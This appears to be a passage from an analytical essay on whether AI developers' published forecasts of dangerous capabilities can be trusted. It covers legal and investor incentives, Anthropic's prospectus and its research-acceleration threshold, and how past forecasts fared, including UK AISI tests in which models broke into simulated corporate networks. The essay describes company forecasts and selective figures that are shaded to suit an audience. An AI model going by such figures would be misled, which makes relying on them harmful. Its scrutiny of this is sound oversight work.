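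A developer's lawyers, its safety staff and the people who talk to its investors will all have opinions about which mistake would be worse, and the published date will probably reflect the opinion of whoever has the most influence. Nobody at the developer is likely to calculate *a*, *b* and *g*.

### Who rewards early dates, and who rewards late ones

Regulators give a developer reasons to shift its forecast in either direction. If it predicts that a capability will arrive soon, they may demand safeguards immediately, so it has a reason to predict a later date. But if the capability then arrives earlier than predicted, they will ask why the developer was unprepared, so it also has a reason to avoid predicting too late a date. This second pressure is weak unless somebody compares forecasts with what happened.

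In American negligence cases, a victim usually has to show that the harm was foreseeable, and a court might treat a developer's own forecast as proof that it was. A developer that published a 40% estimate that its model would soon be able to run a major cyberattack could see that estimate used against it, which is a reason to publish late dates and low probabilities. However, a victim's lawyers could also use a forecast of three years against the developer if internal emails predicted one year. And a developer that gave an early warning can argue that its customers and the authorities knew about the danger. A cautious lawyer might well advise the developer to publish a broad warning with no numbers.

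Investors care most about capabilities they expect to make money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who accepts that argument will welcome an early date for automated AI research, even though Anthropic's safety policy also treats such research as a danger. Hardly any investors would be attracted by a model that might help novices make biological weapons, and an early date for that risk mostly means extra spending and restrictions on sales. Cyber capabilities fall in between, because a model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for paying defenders.

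A developer might therefore publish too early a date for automated research and too late a date for biological weapons. Its errors, averaged across risks, would then show almost no bias. The need to recruit probably adds to the pressure to publish early dates for research, because ambitious engineers like to join a company that expects a breakthrough soon. A start-up that must keep raising money also has more reason to promise an early breakthrough than a company that funds its AI from advertising revenue.

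There is direct evidence that developers worry about rivals. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine confidential data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the material METR could not pass on included forecasts of how future models would score.

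Competition might affect a forecast's date less than the reasons a developer publishes for it. Anthropic let METR publish its broad conclusions and withheld mainly the details behind them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. That may be true, but outsiders can't test it without seeing the details, and a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same explanation.

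If a developer does consider its rivals when choosing what date to publish, they could push the date later or earlier. News that a breakthrough is close might make rivals spend more, which is a reason to publish a late date. It might also persuade investors that those rivals have already lost, which favors an early one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, and a company that wants this has a reason to make the danger look near.

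The public's reaction is harder to predict. People may forgive a false alarm more readily than a catastrophe nobody warned them about, which gives a developer a reason to forecast early dates. But they may stop listening after a few false alarms, and a developer that frightens its customers may lose some of them.

### What American securities law protects

Securities law affects how much a listed developer has to fear from a mistaken forecast. Congress worried that the threat of lawsuits was discouraging companies from publishing forecasts, so it created a safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which shields listed companies from private investor lawsuits over forward-looking statements.

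A company can qualify for protection in two main ways. It can identify the statement as forward-looking and name important factors that could make the outcome different. A general remark that the future is uncertain does not count. If the company doesn't do both, it is still protected unless the investor proves that the speaker actually knew the statement was false.

Because either route to the safe harbour is enough, several federal appeals courts have held that adequate cautionary language protects a forecast even if the speaker didn't believe it. A developer that privately expected a capability in 18 months but published a forecast of 23 months could be protected from shareholder lawsuits if it had listed the right risks. The safe harbour reduces the legal risk of publishing a forecast but does little to ensure that the forecast is honest.

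It is also unclear how far the safe harbour would cover capability forecasts. The Act covers projections of revenue and profit, management's plans for its products, the assumptions behind such statements, and a few other items. A forecast that a model will be able to break into hardened networks might count as an assumption behind a revenue projection, or it might not be covered. The safe harbour does not apply to government enforcement or to lawsuits by the victims of an attack.

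The safe harbour excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of those shares can sue the company over a material falsehood or misleading omission in its registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

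An honest forecaster still has some protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine its basis. Courts may also excuse a forecast that came with specific warnings, under an older judge-made doctrine.

The rules for share offerings punish insincerity and hidden doubts more severely than honest error, which is roughly what supporters of publication would want. But a company selling shares must disclose its material risks and doesn't have to publish projections. It can comply most easily by describing a danger at length without saying when to expect it.

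### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, had to write about dangerous capabilities under these rules. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public.

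Readers disagreed about whether the filing played up or played down the danger. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of share offerings, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, picked out a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was playing the danger down quite a lot and trying to sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing contained little about risks to people other than investors. Nobody can settle the argument, because the filing gives no dates or probabilities to compare with what Anthropic believes.

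Amodei had been more specific outside the prospectus. Ortutay reports that in September he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that took over the entire internet. Ortutay also quotes the prospectus's warning about fast-developing models, which has no such time limit. Legal caution would explain the difference, but so would Amodei's campaign for a slowdown, which gave him a reason to stress how little time was left.

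One passage in the prospectus came close to being a capability forecast. It concerned the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic revised this threshold in the summer of 2026. To reach it, the company must now either build a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress that it can plausibly attribute largely to AI. A forecast alone can therefore be enough to meet the second test.

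Zinner traced the passage through three versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, it announced that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not name those models or give a date or an amount of acceleration.

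The forecast that Anthropic might imminently meet the threshold came true within eight days, but only because Anthropic decided it had met the threshold. It based that decision largely on another forecast, so no outsider could have scored the first one.

Anthropic's statements moved towards an earlier date as the sale approached, but the cause is less clear. The company had a legal reason to make the change, because an investor could sue over a danger it had left out. Courts have also treated a warning that something "may" happen as misleading when it has already happened, which could explain why Anthropic added its past failures to notice an acceleration. The company also had a commercial motive. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the November changes, notes the sceptics' view that a prospectus is partly promotion and that talk of self-improving AI may be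 a sales pitch. Or Anthropic may simply have learned more about its newest models.

Three months earlier, the company had leaned the other way for a different audience. Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report* that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

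The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the company's doubt, and a reader who saw only "not yet" would have thought the threshold further off than Anthropic did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July, though Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

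A developer can also choose what to measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay for the general public, reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. That figure and the factor of less than two describe different things, and both may be right. But a company with several honest measures of progress can give each audience the one that suits it, without publishing a number it doesn't believe.

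### Whether compulsory warnings turn into boilerplate

If the law mostly encourages broad warnings, requiring developers to publish forecasts might produce pages of standard language that nobody reads. Risk factors in company filings are a test of this. Listed American companies could include them voluntarily after 1995 to qualify for the safe harbour, and in 2005 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, made them compulsory in annual reports.

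Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, found that while risk factors were voluntary, companies more likely to face lawsuits listed more risks, changed the wording more from year to year, and wrote more readably. After 2005 the gap narrowed, because companies with less to fear from lawsuits improved. Readers had also been able to learn more about a company's riskiness from the risk factors of the companies most exposed to lawsuits, but that difference disappeared once every company had to publish them.

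The rule did better than sceptics would predict, since it improved the filings of companies that had made little effort. But leading AI developers resemble the companies that were exposed to lawsuits and already had a reason to write careful warnings. Compulsory forecasts might improve the filings of developers that had published nothing useful, but add little for developers that already published useful information.

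Other researchers have found that the content of a warning matters more than the requirement to publish it. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) used software to count details such as names, places, amounts and dates in the risk warnings in companies' annual reports. Share prices reacted more strongly to reports with more specific warnings, and analysts seemed better able to judge those companies' risks. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures* (Campbell and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about them, and that investors took the information into account.

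Long, standardised warnings may be safer for a company than specific ones. Cazier, McMullin and Treu (2021), in *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?*, report that judges and the SEC were less likely to find fault with risk factors written that way. If the same holds for capability forecasts, a developer's lawyers will have good reason to prefer "our models may develop advanced cyber capabilities" to "our models have a 35% chance of developing them by next December". A rule that didn't specify the form of the forecast would let them use the vaguer wording.

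Anthropic's filing supports both sides. Mowshowitz calls such documents mostly repetitive boilerplate, but adds that the important parts still need attention. Anthropic revised the passage on research acceleration twice in about two weeks, which suggests it wasn't routine text. Two days after the final change, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page that the company had met the threshold. Investors' legal protections may therefore have led Anthropic to disclose a fact about safety before its own safety reports did, but the disclosure lacked the date or probability needed for a proper forecast.

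### Whether readers can undo the bias

Shading would matter much less if readers could correct for it. In the first worked example, the developer believes 18 months but publishes 12.6. A reader who knows the size of the shading can add 5.4 months to recover the developer's actual estimate, much as Mandel and Barnes corrected the Canadian analysts' probabilities.

But readers would first have to estimate the bias. If a developer's errors have a standard deviation of 8 months, readers would need about nine independent forecasts with known outcomes to distinguish an average error of 5.4 months clearly from chance. A single developer would take years to provide them.

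To correct for the distortion in a published forecast, readers need to know how uncertain the developer is as well as its incentives. Suppose they know that *a* is three times *b* and see a published date of 12.6 months. The developer's median could be 15.3 months if its beliefs have a standard deviation of 4 months, or 23.4 months if the standard deviation is 16. Publishing several percentiles would help, though a developer could also distort the width of its range.

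The correction can also do harm when incentives change. Suppose readers have learned to add 5.4 months to one company's dates. The company then goes public, worries more about disappointing investors, and publishes a forecast of 23.4 months for a capability it still expects in 18. Readers who still add 5.4 months will prepare for 28.8, twice as large an error as if they had taken the forecast at face value. A scandal, a new chief executive or a new law could have the same effect, and outsiders might not learn of the change until several forecasts had proved wrong.

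The developer also knows that readers are correcting its numbers. If they subtract three months from every date, it can add another three. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed party that can say anything without penalty and wants its audience to believe something slightly different from the truth. In this model, precise statements lose their meaning, and the audience can rely only on broad categories.

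Suppose a capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 24 months, and the developer wants readers to expect it three months later than the true date. Readers can then learn only whether it will arrive "soon", meaning within 6 months, or "later", meaning between 6 and 24. They expect it in 3 months on average if told "soon", and in 15 if told "later". A developer that knows the true date is 6 months away wants them to expect 9, which is equally far from 3 and 15, so it has no reason to prefer either word. It does best to say "soon" if the date is nearer than that and "later" if it is further away, so readers can believe both words. With any finer scale, the developer would sometimes benefit from claiming a later date than the true one. If it wanted to mislead readers by six months or more, they could learn nothing from its forecast.

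"May imminently meet" looks much like one of these broad categories, although lawyers would favour vague wording for their own reasons. The result holds only if lying carries no penalty. Scores, audits and lawsuits penalise lying, so readers can trust finer distinctions, as long as someone can show that the forecaster believed something other than what it published.

Informed readers can do better than the theory suggests when they have evidence of their own. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same risk and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey behind it provided little evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's November assessment with Anthropic's policy and judged that the company had apparently already crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic announced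 that it had met the threshold, though on different grounds. Cotra works at METR but had seen only the public version of the assessment. That version was enough to reach a judgment without relying on the company's wording, but METR could produce the assessment only because Anthropic had given it months of access to confidential data.

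## How accurate AI developers' own predictions have been

Readers can correct for a developer's bias only if they can compare enough of its past forecasts with what happened. Developers and their leaders have made public predictions for several years, some with dates. Most were interview remarks, company goals or warnings without a deadline, and few concerned dangerous capabilities.

### Predicting a model before training it

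OpenAI made some of the most precise predictions on record while it was training GPT-4. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it predicted the model's final loss shortly after training began, without using any partial results. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The researchers had trained much smaller models in the same way, with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and fitted this curve to their losses:

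*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*.

Here *C* is computing power, *b* is negative, and *c* is a floor that the loss can't fall below, however much computing power is used. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor halves whenever computing power grows a hundredfold. If a small model's loss is 0.8 above the floor, the loss of a model with 10,000 times as much computing power should be 0.2 above it. GPT-4's loss was very close to OpenAI's curve.

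OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. These predictions were also good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

Extrapolation would have failed on another task, in which models had to judge whether someone's bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of whether it had paid off. Larger models had done worse at this than smaller ones, but GPT-4 got nearly every answer right.

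In the same report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions about various capabilities before it began training large models, and hoped others would too. It does not appear to have published any such predictions for its later models. In December 2023, OpenAI (2023) also promised to forecast how risks would develop, "so that we can develop lead times on safety and security measures". Its safety team would make the forecasts and report to an internal advisory group. OpenAI may well have made these forecasts, but outsiders haven't seen them and so can't score them.

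Even a perfect prediction of loss would be only part of a capability forecast. A developer would know from it how well a model of a given size will predict text, but not whether the model could hack into a bank or when the developer will train it.

### The public record

Outsiders have checked a few public predictions by developers' leaders. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examines a forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, grades what the site calls the loudest public predictions about AI. The table below combines their verdicts with what the developers have said about their own predictions.

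| Date | Prediction | Kind | Outcome by early December 2026 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI: GPT-4's loss and coding scores | Forecast | Close to the predictions | OpenAI |
| Dec 2024 | Elon Musk (xAI): "increasingly likely" that AI will surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | Forecast | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Jan 2025 | Sam Altman (OpenAI): in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | Forecast | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
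| Jan 2025 | Amodei: by 2026 or 2027, AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | Forecast | Open until the end of 2027 | Nobody yet |
| Feb 2025 | OpenAI: models will cross its High threshold for biology "in the near future" | Forecast | OpenAI treated a model as High in July 2025 | OpenAI |
| Feb 2025 | Anthropic: "substantial probability" that its next model may require stronger safeguards | Forecast | Anthropic switched them on in May 2025 | Anthropic |
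| Mar 2025 | Amodei: AI "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months | Forecast | Not true after seven months | Redwood Research |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI: an automated research intern by September 2026 | Target | OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had met the goal | OpenAI |
| Oct 2025 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Target | Open | Nobody yet |

Companies judged their own predictions in all four cases where the prediction came true, while outsiders judged all three failures. This pattern could arise without companies marking themselves generously, because outsiders tend to pick out leaders' boldest remarks and can't easily check a training curve or a confidential biology test. Still, it means we can't use the table to work out how often developers are right.

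The verdict on Amodei's forecast about code depends on who judges it. Redwood Research read it charitably, as a claim about Anthropic alone, and still concluded that it had not come true. Some teams got about 90% of their finished code from AI, but the average across the company was probably closer to half. The share might have been nearer 90% if it included scripts that people run once and throw away. Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this held "on many teams".

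Redwood Research read Amodei's forecast as giving about a 65% chance that AI would write 90% of code within six months. That forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.42, compared with 0.06 for a forecast of 25% (lower is better). Redwood Research guessed that reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months in all. Amodei therefore seems to have predicted the right development but expected it too soon. That error would matter a great deal to someone scheduling safeguards, but much less to someone deciding whether to learn programming.

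Altman's remark about agents is hard to score because he said only that we "may" see them join the workforce. If no agents had appeared, he could still have said that the chance had been real. The website marked the remark as a miss anyway. Amodei also hedged when he predicted that AI might be writing essentially all code within twelve months, although Redwood Research points out that people often repeat this as a firm prediction.

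Amodei gave a date for his forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things, but he didn't specify how to test it. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by 2027. Redwood Research worried that Anthropic would be slow to admit it if this forecast turned out wrong, since the company benefits from appearing to have been right. By the end of 2027, AI could easily be better than Nobel laureates at mathematics but worse than a competent assistant at some everyday task, and people would disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

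OpenAI's two dates for automated research are targets, and Altman said when he announced them that the company might totally fail. Meeting a target shows that a company did what it set out to do, but not how likely it had thought success was. OpenAI also decided what counted as an automated research intern. If it had published a probability for each date and a list of tasks the intern had to complete, readers could have scored its forecasting separately from its engineering.

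### Warnings about a developer's own thresholds

Some developers have also warned that their models were about to cross one of the developers' own thresholds, which is closer to a capability forecast. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. Five months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached that threshold, which OpenAI calls High.

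Anthropic gave its warning the same month, when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 three months later. Transformer quoted a similar warning from Google about cyber risks in the "next few months".

OpenAI and Anthropic correctly predicted that a change was coming, and customers or officials who listened had several months to prepare. But both companies acted as a precaution. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent had the capabilities that define the High level, and Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of the danger months after switching on the safeguards. The companies had correctly forecast their own decisions, but it remains unclear whether they had correctly forecast what their models could do.

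The companies also made these forecasts at short range, when their tests already showed models close to the threshold. That is much easier than giving a date two years ahead. A developer that warned "soon" before every threshold would eventually be right each time, so we would also need cases where developers said a threshold was still far off to find out whether they can tell near thresholds from distant ones.

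### How outsiders did

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with 18 months of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. AI experts expected progress to be slower than it was, and the public and superforecasters expected it to be slower still. Todd suggests that expecting leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have worked pretty well. Redwood Research's guess about AI-written code falls within that range.

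Todd had also made predictions as a member of LEAP, a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. Fewer than a quarter of its experts expected AI to master the problems even by the end of 2030.

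People outside the companies also underestimated commercial success. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was already $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, which would earn a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up.

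Not every outsider underestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that described very rapid progress, has been among the more accurate forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, estimates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

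These results don't show that leaders are better forecasters than superforecasters. Most of the questions depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so dozens of correct answers may amount to little more than one correct guess. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and for that reason they predicted too little progress on several questions. Anyone who had assumed the faster trend would have done well on almost every question, and if progress had slowed, the leaders would have looked reckless on the same questions.

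Leaders also had advantages unrelated to judgment. They could see unreleased models and decide how much computing power to buy. Some also had reasons to predict early dates, and that bias can be mistaken for skill when progress speeds up. Todd compared leaders' broad public statements with panel members' answers to precise questions, so the two groups' accuracy is not directly comparable.

### Why benchmark scores are easier to forecast

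Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI, asked 421 people to predict test scores and OpenAI's own risk ratings for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecasts of test scores were mostly good. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best model got 40.7%. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the median forecast was 88% and the result was 80.9%. For simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%.

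Their worst error was on Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, where they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Epoch AI thinks some forecasters ignored the existing trend, while others expected developers to avoid reporting high scores that might attract scrutiny. The organisers had also told them that the best score so far was 35%, but according to Binksmith and colleagues, a US government institute had already measured 45%.

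Forecasters of benchmark scores have several advantages. They know exactly which problems the model must solve, and anyone with access can run the test. Earlier models provide a trend to extend, and developers often work hard to raise the score, which makes further progress more likely. The benchmark's range also limits the error, so a forecast of 62% can't be off by more than 62 points, whereas a forecast of a date can be off by decades.

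The trend can still be easy to misread. Todd realized that under steady progress, a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both scores double. A forecaster who looked only at the two-point gain would expect the next gain to be small too, and would underestimate progress just before scores rose sharply.

OpenAI's risk ratings were harder to forecast. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cyber risk rating from Low to Medium in 2025, a 65% chance of the same change for autonomy, and a 30% chance of a rise to High for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised the cyber and autonomy ratings early in the year. In April, it replaced its framework, dropping persuasion as a category and redefining the biological one.

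The forecasters' score depends on how one resolves the biological question. Binksmith and colleagues said in May 2025 that they would have to call it ambiguous because the category had changed. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the original definition. The average Brier score on the other two questions is a respectable 0.14, but counting the biological question as a yes raises the average over all three to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. A developer's forecasts would be open to the same dispute whenever it rewrote its tiers.

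The wording of the old definition probably contributed to the low forecast. A model reached High if it helped an expert develop a new kind of threat *or* gave someone with basic training meaningful help in creating a threat. Many forecasters argued that a model would struggle to invent new threats, and they seem to have been right, but they paid less attention to the second condition. Suppose a forecaster gives the first condition a 10% chance and the second a 40% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is met is 1 − 0.9 × 0.6, or 46%, so a forecast based mainly on the first condition will be much too low.

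The date when a developer declares a tier reached also depends on how cautious it is. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months and estimates from its tests that the chance of a dangerous capability is 5% for the first model, 25% for the second and 60% for the third. It would declare the tier reached with the second model if its threshold were a chance of at least 20%, but six months later, with the third, if it waited until the capability was more likely than not. Forecasting the date therefore requires predicting the developer's caution as well as its models' capabilities.

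Predicting what a company will say can be easier than predicting what its model can do. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expected that one or more companies would "claim" to have created artificial general intelligence, probably in 2026 or 2027. Readers can check whether a company has made that claim without agreeing on what the term means.

Forecasting panels have had trouble with loose wording too. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world looked most like a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average expert answered 23%. The organisers at first misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected. A panel vote provides an answer when no measurement exists, but forecasters then have to predict other people's opinions.

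Developers can get around these problems by forecasting scores on tests of dangerous skills. For its 2024 paper on dangerous capabilities, Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would first do well on the paper's tests. Their median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the capability. These forecasts can be checked if someone keeps running the same tests, but Google does not appear to have published a comparison with actual results. Even a high test score would not show how much damage a model could do outside the test.

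### Cyber capability in 2026

Governments and developers probably measure hacking more closely than any other dangerous AI skill, so forecasters have a better chance of predicting it than most. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the 32-step attack would take human experts 20 hours.

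The network was small and weakly defended, and nobody was watching for intruders. AISI therefore said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and it began building harder tests.

AISI also estimated the length of hacking task, measured by the time an expert would need, that each model could complete 80% of the time (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by a wide margin.

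A forecaster who relied on either trend would have expected much slower progress than occurred. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, could reliably complete tasks that took an expert 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there requires a 30-fold increase, or about 4.9 doublings, which would take 39 months at the November rate and 23 at the February rate. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced just over six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

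This comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking at the time, and AISI had timed few human experts on the six longest tasks. AISI also warned that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular threshold. But the revised figure, which came from the best data any public body had, was out of date within months.

In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model its highest cybersecurity rating for the first time. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a web browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

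AISI's harder network, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It had stronger security than earlier networks and, unlike them, no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

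Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate if every model fails a test until one passes it every time. AISI's April test was more useful for forecasting because it counted how many of the 32 steps each model completed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22, so progress was visible before any model could reliably finish.

It is hard to find anyone who publicly forecast how long the Zero Energy test would hold. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". Designing a hard test involves an implicit prediction about how long it will stay hard, and these designers specialised in the subject and had seen Mythos Preview's results. De Zoete gave no earlier date or probability, so we can't say how wrong they were, but his account is credible because people seldom invent mistakes of their own.

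OpenAI had given some warning, but not of the Critical tier. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, the tier below, though a company can plan for an outcome it thinks unlikely. In February 2026 it first treated a model as High for cyber. About seven months later it declared that a model had reached Critical, apparently without having published a date or probability for it.

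A forecast may nonetheless exist, because under the European Code, once OpenAI had a model at High, its unredacted framework should have included an estimate of when it would reach Critical. Comparing that estimate with September 2026 would be one of the best available tests of a developer's foresight, but only OpenAI and the AI Office could do it.

People judging a forecast would have to agree on what it was about. In 2023, OpenAI defined its Critical level as the ability to build attacks of every severity "across all software projects", or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a general goal. The current definition requires only "many" hardened systems. A model could well meet it but fall short of the older requirement about all software, so someone who set a date in 2023 based on that requirement might now seem to have predicted too late a date.

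The outside evidence supports OpenAI's rating but doesn't settle whether it was right. AISI said its results were consistent with the Critical rating for both models. But Zero Energy was a simulation with no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Timing also complicates scoring a forecast. If a forecast had asked whether a model would reach the tier by the end of October, a judge relying on OpenAI's September declaration would have answered yes, but one waiting for AISI's confirmation would not have had it until December.

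### Inferring skill from a few predictions

People often judge forecasters by one or two predictions they remember. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but to know whether he is a good forecaster we would need the rest of his predictions, including the forgotten ones.

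With enough forecasters, some will have impressive records by luck. Suppose 200 commentators each make three predictions, and each prediction independently has a 20% chance of coming true. Each commentator has a 0.8% chance of getting all three right, but there is an 80% chance that at least one of the 200 will.

Choosing predictions because they attracted attention can make forecasters look less accurate than they are. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the twelve predictions it tracks, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 had come true. Todd looked at the same industry and found its leaders only slightly too optimistic. One success in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 70%, so the website's result would be weak evidence even if it had chosen its predictions at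 random. The website also counts a missed deadline as a complete failure, while Todd gives credit for being nearly right.

A hit rate also means little without the probabilities assigned to the predictions. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores ten predictions about what AI would be unable to do that year. By August, one that the forecaster had been 80% sure of had failed, because models had finished two Pokémon games. If the forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five predictions made with that confidence should fail. Because the forecaster had written down all ten in advance, readers could see the failure alongside the other nine predictions.

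Predicting benchmark scores well may not show skill on larger questions either. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well in the 2025 survey as people who expected it later. Two forecasters could have equally good records on next year's scores and still disagree by a decade about when human-level AI will arrive. If a regulator trusted a developer's long-range forecasts because its short-range ones were accurate, the long-range ones could easily turn out wrong.

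Distinguishing a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right half the time takes about 37 independent yes-or-no predictions, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The table above has nine entries from three companies. Two are still open, and several depend on the same trend, so they are not independent.

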